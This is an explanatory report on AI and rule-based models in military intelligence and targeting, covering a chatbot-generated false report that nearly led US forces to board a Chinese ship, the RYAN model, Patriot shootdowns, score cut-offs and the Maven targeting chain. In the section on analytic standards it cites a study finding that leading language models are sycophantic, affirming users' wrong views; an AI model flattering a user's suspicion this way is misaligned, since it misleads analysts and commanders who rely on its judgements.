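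GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for its whole workforce, is easy to confuse with these classified systems. The Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal, which already offered Gemini, on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). It approved that version of ChatGPT for unclassified work only (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

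### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026) that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had indicated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

The episode began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within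 the military.

Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

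CNN had four anonymous sources for the episode, and two of them for the boarding party. Many other outlets carried the story within days, but they were repeating CNN's account, and at least one made a stronger claim. CNN wrote of components for a weapons programme, but the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* has "nuclear arms on board". The Pentagon didn't answer CNN's questions. A defence official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification, which neither confirms nor denies the account.

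CNN could not determine what the cargo really was, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the destination is also missing from the story. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the late check, what earlier checks the report passed or whether the analyst had any doubts. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its use of secret intercepts suggests a tool on a classified network, though an analyst could have pasted the material in.

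The most important unknown for preventing a repeat is the step at which the error arose. CNN described a chatbot fusing open and secret material, which suggests that the error came from combining the two, as with the *Halcyon*. But the search might have returned a record about another ship, or the model might have misstated a single accurate document. Each of these errors needs a different repair. Better matching of names would help with the wrong ship, but not with an inference that no document supported.

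### Why a standard format persuades

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the finished product as the kind of document military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They had some reason to trust such documents, because writing a standard report used to take skilled work, so the format was indirect evidence that a trained person had gone through the material.

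Suppose that 90 per cent of carefully checked drafts were once put into the standard format, but only 10 per cent of unchecked ones were, because an analyst or a supervisor usually stopped them. Seeing the format multiplied the odds that someone had checked the report by nine. If a model can put any draft into the format in a minute, nearly all the unchecked drafts will have it too, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about whether a report was checked. They will probably go on trusting the format for some time, because it looks the same as before.

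According to MeriTalk's account of the Army tools, a Pentagon task force built an agent for security staff at the football World Cup that cut the time needed to write a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. This gave officials more time to coordinate their responses. Automating the writing may lose little when an officer is reporting something they have just seen. It may lose more when an analyst is drawing an inference from several sources, because the analyst might notice while writing that one of them doesn't fit.

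The conversion can introduce errors. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, summarise a mission report. They found that it could change the format and length several times while keeping the essential points. In a more recent Microsoft test, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Bubble and the Growing National Security Problem*, frontier models corrupted an average of 25 per cent of a document's content after 20 rounds of interaction, and the corruption was worse in longer documents. The results are compatible, since a few changes to one report are much easier than 20 rounds of editing. A single conversion, like the one in the ship case, is closer to Johansson and Riihonen's trial.

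Even a perfect conversion would have kept the false conclusion about the ship. It would also have separated that conclusion from the chat that produced it, where a reader could have seen how the analyst worded the question and perhaps which documents the answer was based on.

### Four analytic standards

The US directive ICD 203 sets nine standards for analysts' work, four of which apply directly to language models that read and write intelligence reports. The available tests mostly measure something narrower than the standards, so they support only rough judgments.

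**Sourcing.** A retrieval system can help with the required description of sources by attaching a reference to each sentence, and ordinary software can confirm that the cited document exists and contains the quoted words. Checking whether the document supports the sentence is harder. For example, a reference to the manifest after the claim about the *Halcyon* would point to a real document, but that document lists only pumps. A model can also copy out a source's reliability grade if the grade is in the passage it received.

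Reviewers also need to reconstruct how an answer was produced. When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. Current models are far more capable, but their answers can still vary, so an agency has to keep the prompt and the retrieved passages. A well-built system can meet the clerical part of this standard, but judging whether to believe a source still takes someone who knows about it.

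A language model can easily use the approved terms for likelihood, but the terms have to match how often its judgements turn out to be true. Between 55 and 80 of every 100 judgements it marks "likely" should be correct. Engineers can check this against known answers, as they do with a detector's scores, but the check is much harder for intelligence questions, where the truth may take years to emerge or may never emerge.

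Current models often express doubt, particularly when a user asks for it, so three former intelligence officers overstate the problem when they complain, in The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, that these tools never admit to being unsure. Their better evidence is a study in *Science* which found that all eleven leading models it tested were sycophantic, meaning they tended to affirm a user's views even when those views were wrong. An analyst who already suspects a ship may therefore get a more confident answer than the documents justify. Models meet this standard in form, by stating a probability, but an agency shouldn't rely on that probability until it has tested the model on similar questions.

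**Assumptions.** The directive requires analysts to keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgements. By CNN's account, this is the standard the ship report most clearly failed, because an inference about the cargo reached commanders as if it were a finding. A user can instruct a model to mark each sentence as either "stated in a source" or "inferred". Software or a person can then check the first group against the documents, which leaves a shorter list for an expert to examine. The model also generates the labels, though, so one that has mistaken two companies for one may well mark the result as "stated". With checking, models can meet much of this standard, which is probably the easiest of the four to enforce.

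**Alternatives.** Where uncertainty is significant, analysts should consider other explanations, which models are good at listing. A current model asked for innocent uses of 40 vacuum pumps would suggest milking machines, food packaging and several others within seconds. The analyst could then search again for "civilian buyers of vacuum pumps", which would bring the missing customs record near the top of the results.

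But someone has to ask the model for alternatives. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper from February 2026 which found that a popular chatbot's default way of talking to people gave them false confidence and kept them within their existing biases. Listing alternatives at the end of a report doesn't meet the standard if the conclusion was fixed before anyone drew up the list. A model can supply the alternatives, but the analyst has to look for evidence that would distinguish between them.

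The remaining standards cover relevance, logic, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and the use of visuals. A model can compare a new draft with last month's and list every judgement that has changed. No drafting tool can make a report accurate when the intelligence holdings are wrong. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said that the agency's analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI tools give them.

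### What citations and reviewers can catch

Defenders of these tools can fairly point out that the late check worked, since officials went back to the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the boarding. People can also make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Giving up the models would also carry risks, because a true warning that nobody reads can do as much harm as a false one. The National Security Agency uses language technology to translate more than 90 languages and sort through millions of intercepted communications, far more than its analysts could read.

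The former intelligence officers suggest managing a model like a human source, by learning its record on the particular task and testing what it produces. Citations make this practical because a reviewer can open the passage behind a claim. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 reports contain a serious unsupported claim. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of these when they open the cited passages but only 20 per cent when they read just the polished text, 10 get through in the first case and 40 in the second. An agency could describe both arrangements as human review, so that description alone gives little reassurance that serious errors will be caught.

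There are reasons to expect the weaker kind. Defense One also describes Wharton research from January 2026, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some of CNN's sources said that AI had increased the pressure to produce intelligence quickly and that analysts, especially younger ones, tended to trust the tools, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, also citing CNN's sources, adds that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching them. The Pentagon could still be sincere about rigorous verification if each organisation checks in its own way, but an officer who receives a report from another command then cannot know what that command checked.

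For now, some managers are more eager to enforce the use of the tools than checks on them. One official told Vincent about an order that staff not bring in any product they hadn't run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn to use it.

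## Rule-based models and why services rely on them too much

Intelligence staffs used written rules to turn reports into warnings long before they had machine learning, and they still do. Some of these rule-based models fit on a sheet of paper, and anyone with the sheet can apply them.

### Lists, templates and scorecards

The simplest rule-based model is a list of indicators, which are events that analysts expect to see if a particular thing is about to happen. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual on intelligence analysis instructs analysts to write down rival explanations of what an enemy is doing and list the activities they would expect under each. They review the lists regularly and favour an explanation according to how many of its indicators have changed. The Army tells them never to rely on a single indicator, partly because several are harder for an enemy to fake. It also warns that a list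 can mislead when its assumptions are outdated or too narrow.

A template does something similar on a map. *Part C*, an Army course text, defines it as a scale drawing of a force's structure, deployment or capabilities. For example, staff draw how an enemy brigade normally defends a river, then adjust the drawing for the terrain and weather. If a patrol then finds the guns where the template puts them, the staff have a good idea where to look for the headquarters. The template is less reliable when the enemy's habits are less regular. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3*, a manual on studying the enemy and the ground before an operation, notes that several opponents have spent decades watching how US forces fight and adapting to it, and that the capabilities of irregular groups can change fast.

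Counting indicators treats them all as equally important. A weighted scorecard gives each indicator points and adds up the points for those staff have observed. Suppose a headquarters uses the scorecard below and warns of an attack across the river when the total reaches 60 points.

| Indicator | Points | Attack in the usual style | Flood relief | Attack in a new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging vehicles within 10 km of the river | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
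| Guns moved up to the river | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Military radios fall silent | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| New fuel dumps | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Soldiers' leave cancelled | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **75** | **30** |

The card works well against the attack its designers had in mind, which scores 90 even though nobody reported the cancelled leave. But it can raise a false alarm over the engineers who came to replace the town's washed-away bridge. If the flood has also knocked out the radio masts, and the army sends fuel and recalled soldiers to help, the relief work scores 75.

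A year later the enemy has noticed that drones easily find bridging vehicles. Its troops now cross in civilian barges, supported by rockets fired from 60 kilometres back, and refuel at ordinary filling stations. The model gives the attack a score of 30, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

The arithmetic was correct in all of these cases. Lowering the alarm threshold to 30 would catch the new attack, but the alarm would also sound whenever the enemy's engineers drove to the river for a training exercise. Adding barges to the card would help if someone thought of them beforehand. A learned model would probably have done no better, because its training examples of past crossings would also have been full of bridging vehicles. But an officer can read a five-line card and ask what would happen if the enemy came without bridging vehicles, which is much harder to do with a learned model.

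### The Soviet RYAN model

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began building a far larger scorecard to warn of a surprise nuclear attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a top-secret review declassified in 2015, is the fullest official American account. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer. The resulting model, RYAN (VRYAN in the review), went into service in 1979.

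RYAN reportedly held 40,000 weighted elements, drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The model combined these inputs into a single number for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

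| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against a US first strike |
| 45 | The model's actual result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would warn leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. According to one passage, whose source is still redacted, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and considered the model's influence on Soviet leaders unclear. The Board suspected that a number appealed to these leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

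The score may have been a reasonable measure of Soviet weakness. American simulations that approximated RYAN suggested that, after a surprise US attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its plans required. The weak point was the inference about US intent. A ratio of strength can't show whether anyone in Washington intended to attack, so that inference depended entirely on the KGB analysts' premise that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority.

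From 1981 the KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of preparations for war. Some of the tasks had an obvious purpose, such as finding out about NATO's war plans. Others were less obvious, such as watching banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and tracking sales of fine jewellery. By 1983 stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. The London station sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list of signs to look for, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

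The odds method used for the relay station shows how little such a report changes the odds of war. Suppose officers in a large city would come across a blood drive in 99 per cent of months when a government was secretly preparing for war, and in 95 per cent of all other months. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the government is preparing for war by 99/95, or about 1.04, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1.04 to 1,000.

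Moscow rarely had what it needed to make that correction. The London officers increasingly doubted the effort, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong about American plans. The station still forwarded whatever seemed to fit. Reports arrived without specific sources or context. In March 1984 London took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The Advisory Board described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried.

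A CIA (1997) monograph on the war scare similarly concluded that the KGB had abandoned proper tradecraft in collecting these warnings. It traced RYAN partly to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941. A war that had ended almost four decades earlier thus considerably influenced both the computer model and the list of signs.

The fear was probably most dangerous in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and suspended most military flights, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The Advisory Board concluded that the alarm was genuine, contradicting US estimates from 1984 that had dismissed it as propaganda. Historians still disagree vehemently, according to the National Security Archive (2015), the research group that got the board's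 review released. RYAN was only one of several causes of the alarm. Soviet leaders were also worried about new American missiles in Europe, which they calculated cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. The evidence supports the view that RYAN fed an existing fear, but it does not show that a computer nearly started a war.

### The Patriot shootdowns

RYAN's results went to a committee once a month, but when a rule controls a weapon, people may have only a minute to notice a mistake.

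The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them with criteria in its software and shoots down those it identifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft a request to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

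The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly reply. A crude version of the rule might be "If an object is descending towards the battery and does not identify itself, classify it as an anti-radiation missile." The real criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it came in to land. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

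The criteria were one of several contributory factors. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, but he specifically mentioned the wide criteria. US Central Command gave a narrower account, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, but its failure explains only why the software didn't recognise the Tornado as friendly.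 The software classified it as a missile because the criteria were so broad.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". They treated three errors as independent confirmation. Central Command's summary did not explain why anyone took the jet for a missile, so faulty criteria are publicly documented only in the Tornado case.

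Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, make both shootdowns less surprising. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly hit them all. In the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. The Board described a largely automatic way of operating that would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

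*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review, found that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and crews' training never covered it. Instructors taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and the Army's inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also become worse at tracking everything else in the air because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

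Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since engineers, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years earlier. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the formal authority to hold fire, but the people who had written the criteria held much of the effective authority, and none of them were there to see the aircraft coming in to land.

Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but people can misidentify aircraft too. In December 2024, the crew of a US cruiser shot down a Navy jet that was preparing to land on its own carrier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (2026).

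### Cut-offs on learned scores

Learned models haven't removed the need for rules. A program that turns a model's scores into target nominations usually needs a *cut-off* that someone has to choose, such as "nominate every vehicle that scores 0.7 or more". According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir advertises the user-written triggers in MetaConstellation as a way for operators to fit the platform to their own needs. User-written rules can bring local knowledge into the system, but two headquarters with the same model may then produce very different target lists.

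The region in the earlier example has 100,000 vehicles, 200 of them missile launchers. Suppose the detector had a cut-off of 0.5, and staff now try others.

| Cut-off | Launchers nominated | Other vehicles nominated | Length of list | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 60 | 180 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 400 | 560 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 998 | 1,178 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 192 | 5,000 | 5,192 | 4% |

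Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a commander three times as many targets, even though the enemy has no more launchers and the model is no better. Only 40 of the 380 added vehicles are launchers, about one in ten. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 4,014 vehicles, of which 12 are launchers, or about one in 335. The added vehicles always contain a smaller share of launchers than the list as a whole, so the list's average accuracy makes a lower cut-off look better than it is. The Israeli army's Lavender, which gave scores to people in Gaza, is the best-known system to raise this problem.

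Choosing a cut-off means weighing one kind of error against another. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, B the harm from leaving a real launcher alone and C the harm from nominating the wrong vehicle. Nominating does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong nomination leads directly to a strike and is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, a vehicle should be nominated only if the probability that it is a launcher is above 0.9. If a nomination only sends an image to an analyst, a missed launcher might be 99 times as bad as a wasted look, and the right cut-off is then 0.01. Staff couldn't apply these cut-offs directly to the scores in the table because the scores are not accurate probabilities. Only 67 per cent of the vehicles scoring 0.9 or more are launchers.

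Even if the probabilities were perfect, a single cut-off for the whole region would treat C as the same everywhere. A wrong nomination does far more harm if the vehicle is parked beside a hospital than if it is alone in the desert. Staff could set a different cut-off for each place, but they would need reliable information about what is there.

### Why staff fall back on rules

Suppose an officer receives only the message "Vehicle 4417: 0.87". The officer doesn't know how old the image is, what else the vehicle might be or whether the model has worked well in this kind of terrain. The U.S. Army manual warns analysts that they will struggle to assess information if they don't understand the context in which someone provided it. But anyone can see that 0.87 is above a cut-off of 0.8, so the less context officers get with a score, the more tempting it is for them to rely on the cut-off.

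Rules are also easy to explain and audit. An officer can state one in a sentence to a superior or a lawyer, and an inspector can check months later whether staff followed it. Reconstructing why somebody thought a vehicle looked suspicious is much harder.

An officer who follows a rule also has some protection if things go wrong. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had acted within existing procedures and the rules of engagement, and no one faced discipline over either aircraft. That was probably fair to the crews. But an officer who departs from a rule and is wrong can defend the decision only by citing their own judgement, which gives cautious people a reason to follow a rule they doubt.

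*A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018) gives some better reasons for caution about learned models. Mistakes in combat are grave, so commanders need to be able to interpret a model's output before they can trust it. Forces often fight in new places, for which engineers have little training data, and against enemies who try to deceive them. Models have become much more capable since 2018, and language models can now give reasons in plain words, although those reasons don't always match the computation that produced the answer. Staff can write a rule for a new war without any training data. But new places and deceptive enemies also make old rules fail, so a service often most needs to keep revising its rules in the same conditions that push it towards them.

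### When a rule is the better choice

In both the RYAN and Patriot cases, people kept using a rule after the situation it was written for had changed, and procedures discouraged questions. These cases can't show how often services rely on rules too much, because they are famous for having gone wrong. A warning list that works for 20 years without incident is unlikely to be the subject of a declassified report.

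Written rules are easier to repair than neural networks. The British inquiry could identify what was wrong with Patriot's criteria and describe better ones. If a neural network had made the same mistake, investigators might have had to run thousands of radar tracks through it to find the cause. This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows, and nobody could have understood RYAN by reading its 40,000 weighted elements.

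Rules are also the natural way to impose legal limits. If a hospital is on a no-strike list, software can remove it from the nominations whatever its score. If a learned ranking treated protected status as just another input, a high enough military value might outweigh it. But the rule protects only what is on the list, so it does not protect a hospital that the database still records as a barracks.

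Simple scorecards can also beat experts. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared trained professionals with statistical formulas at tasks such as predicting which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas usually did as well or better, and later research has largely supported him. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas with equal weights often did well. One reason is that an expert who sees the same file on Monday and on Friday may reach two different conclusions, while a formula gives the same answer both times. These results come mostly from settings with many similar cases and known outcomes, where nobody is changing their behaviour to defeat the formula. They are therefore a better guide to predicting when trucks will break down than to predicting a surprise attack.

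Meehl also recognised an exception. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema on most Friday evenings, and then he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula that week. Similarly, an officer who knows that the bridge has gone in the flood should overrule the scorecard's 75. But if officers also overrule it on every hunch, they will lose the consistency that made it worth using.

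## How a machine's recommendation becomes a military decision

An officer can overrule a machine's score only if the decision is still open when the score arrives. In the Maven Smart System, several people see a proposed target before anyone fires, but software has already chosen much of what they see at each stage. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command was using the system. By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

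### One target, eight steps

Suppose a headquarters is searching for missile launchers, and a drone films a long vehicle backing into a shed on an industrial estate. CSIS has used public demonstrations, press reports and company documents to reconstruct how Maven handles such a target. The formal procedure is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine manual on targeting. The 2018 edition is the latest available to the public, but the Pentagon has revised the manual since, most recently in April 2026, so some details may have changed.

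The joint force commander leads all the services' forces in an operation. Component commanders under them lead the air, land and sea forces.

| Step | Who holds formal authority | What software may already have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody decides on the target yet, but staff choose the feeds, models and cut-offs | Which objects get a box and which go unnoticed |
| Confirming the label | An analyst | The label on offer, such as "launcher" |
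| Nomination | A component commander | Which records and images go with the proposal |
| Ranking | The joint force commander or a delegate | The draft order, and so what falls near the bottom |
| Pairing with a weapon | A component commander | Which aircraft and batteries appear, and in what order |
| Approval | The joint force commander or a delegate | The summary that the approver reads |
| Strike | The commander of the firing unit | The coordinates that reach the unit |
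| Damage assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Which images they compare |

An analyst first confirms the detector's label, "launcher". CSIS calls this "validation", but the doctrine manual uses that word for a later check, in which a board or similar body has to establish that the target fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Readers told that a person "validated" a target may therefore assume the board's check took place when only the analyst's did. An analyst can identify the vehicle correctly without knowing who else uses the shed.

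Staff then nominate the shed as a target and build an electronic folder for it, with imagery, intelligence and legal notes. They must also say what a strike might harm and what intelligence it would gain or lose. Under a 2016 instruction quoted in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, a folder without at least minimal entries on both points is incomplete and should not go to the intelligence agencies for vetting.

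### Vetting as an option

Target vetting is a check, before approval, that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Agencies such as the CIA and the NGA review the target's folder and say whether they agree with its description of the place. This step is the most likely to reveal that a supposed army depot is now a school or a tractor dealership.

The 2018 manual makes vetting optional. The joint force commander asks for it when there's a high risk that staff have misunderstood what a target is, or when civilians may use it too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention from the riskiest cases. This argument is sensible because analysts are scarce, and it gets stronger as target lists get longer. If the agencies could vet 50 targets a day, in one day they would cover half of a list of 100 but only 1 per cent of a list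 of 5,000.

The weakness is that someone has to suspect a problem before asking for the check. If the database calls the shed an army depot and doesn't mention other users, nothing in the folder suggests a high risk. A wrong record that shows no sign of doubt, as was apparently the case with the Minab school, may therefore seem not to need vetting. The manual is also slightly confusing, because its next paragraph describes validation as a check on "vetted candidate targets", as if all of them had been through vetting, which is optional.

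The commander can approve a target over the agencies' objections. According to the manual, their comments are meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Responsibility therefore stays with the commander whether the agencies agreed, objected or never saw the folder.

### How ranking and pairing narrow the choice

Commanders usually have more targets than aircraft. Staff merge the components' nominations into one list in order of priority and draw a line where they expect resources to run out. Doctrine treats this line as an estimate, so a target below it may still be hit, but targets near the top are more likely to be.

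Staff judge a target's importance partly by how soon its loss would affect the enemy and how quickly the enemy could repair or replace it. The shed matters more if the launchers have nowhere else to hide. Some of these judgements depend on the rest of the list. Destroying two bridges achieves little if a third on the same river still stands, and according to the manual, removing a single target can make a whole list ineffective. A program that scores each bridge separately would not account for this unless its designers had allowed for it.

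Maven helps to prioritise targets and recommend weapons, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*. The weights it uses to rank targets are not public. The commander sets priorities in words, such as "missiles before supply depots", and somebody has to turn those words into numbers. The same target could rank 40th or 400th depending on how they do this.

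Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could carry out the strike. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. If a rocket battery can hit the shed in four minutes and a jet with a small bomb needs 20, the battery comes first when the options are sorted by time. But if there is a clinic next door, the jet is probably the better choice, and none of the three criteria would show that.

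Doctrine does require staff to consider the clinic. Trained specialists estimate the likely harm to civilians, and staff should also consider wider effects, such as diplomatic consequences. Software can help. Target Workbench, a Palantir application for targeting staff, has an optional AI function that searches free text and other messy data for signs of civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The function could find the kind of remark that a bare ranking leaves out, if someone turns it on and the remark is in a system it can search.

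The joint force commander or a delegate approves targets, and a military lawyer advises on the law. Sensitive targets go through an extra review. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven, completed this review within two hours in an exercise. It also reports that staff sent targets digitally to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and that a B-52 dropped live bombs at a base in North Carolina.

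After a strike, the same feeds show the result. A satellite image can confirm that a shed has burned down, but rarely what was in it. If staff record the target as destroyed and count that as a success, the figures will improve equally whether the shed held launchers or tractors.

### What the speed figures measure

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported the best-known comparison, from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, in which roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The study, for a Georgetown University research centre, drew on interviews with people who had built or used the system and on a visit to an exercise, but did not give the underlying measurements. Later accounts have repeated the comparison without adding evidence.

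The corps' commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and its troops fired at practice targets. The figure is therefore good evidence that Maven saves an enormous amount of labour, but not of how often 20 people would mistake a tractor shed for a missile shelter in a real war. Probasco also reported the army's next goal, 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

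In the war with Iran, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as calling the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which was carried out without Maven. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile. The same staff might process ten times as many targets while the whole force strikes only twice as many, because the supply of aircraft and missiles also limits strikes.

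The pace also fell quickly. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives the Pentagon's total for the first 96 hours as more than 2,000 targets. If about 1,000 of those came on the first day, the next three days averaged roughly 330 each. Planners normally prepare target lists long before a war, so many of the first day's targets had probably been on file for months or years. People may have had plenty of time to check them, though that doesn't guarantee anyone did.

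Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures are for capacity, and nobody has reported 5,000 strikes in a day. The fivefold gain that an anonymous NGA official described also comes from Manson's book, so the two are probably the same claim.

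To illustrate why the difference matters, suppose twenty reviewers each work for 24 hours. They have 28,800 minutes between them. The actual staffing in the Iran war is not public.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target if all 20 work around the clock | Minutes per target in 12-hour shifts | Reviewers needed around the clock for 28.8 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 14.4 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 100 |

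A reviewer with half an hour could open the target's record, find the date of the latest image and call whoever wrote an odd remark, but one with less than six minutes could perhaps do only one of these. A headquarters could hire more reviewers, but that would reverse some of the staff savings that made Maven attractive.

It could also spend its time unevenly. If reviewers took two minutes over each of 4,500 straightforward targets, they would have almost 40 minutes for each of the other 500. Any competent staff would probably work this way, which makes the sorting into easy and hard cases extremely important. If software does the sorting from the same records, a target with a wrong but tidy record will get the two-minute review.

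### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public account of people quickly approving a machine's proposals comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

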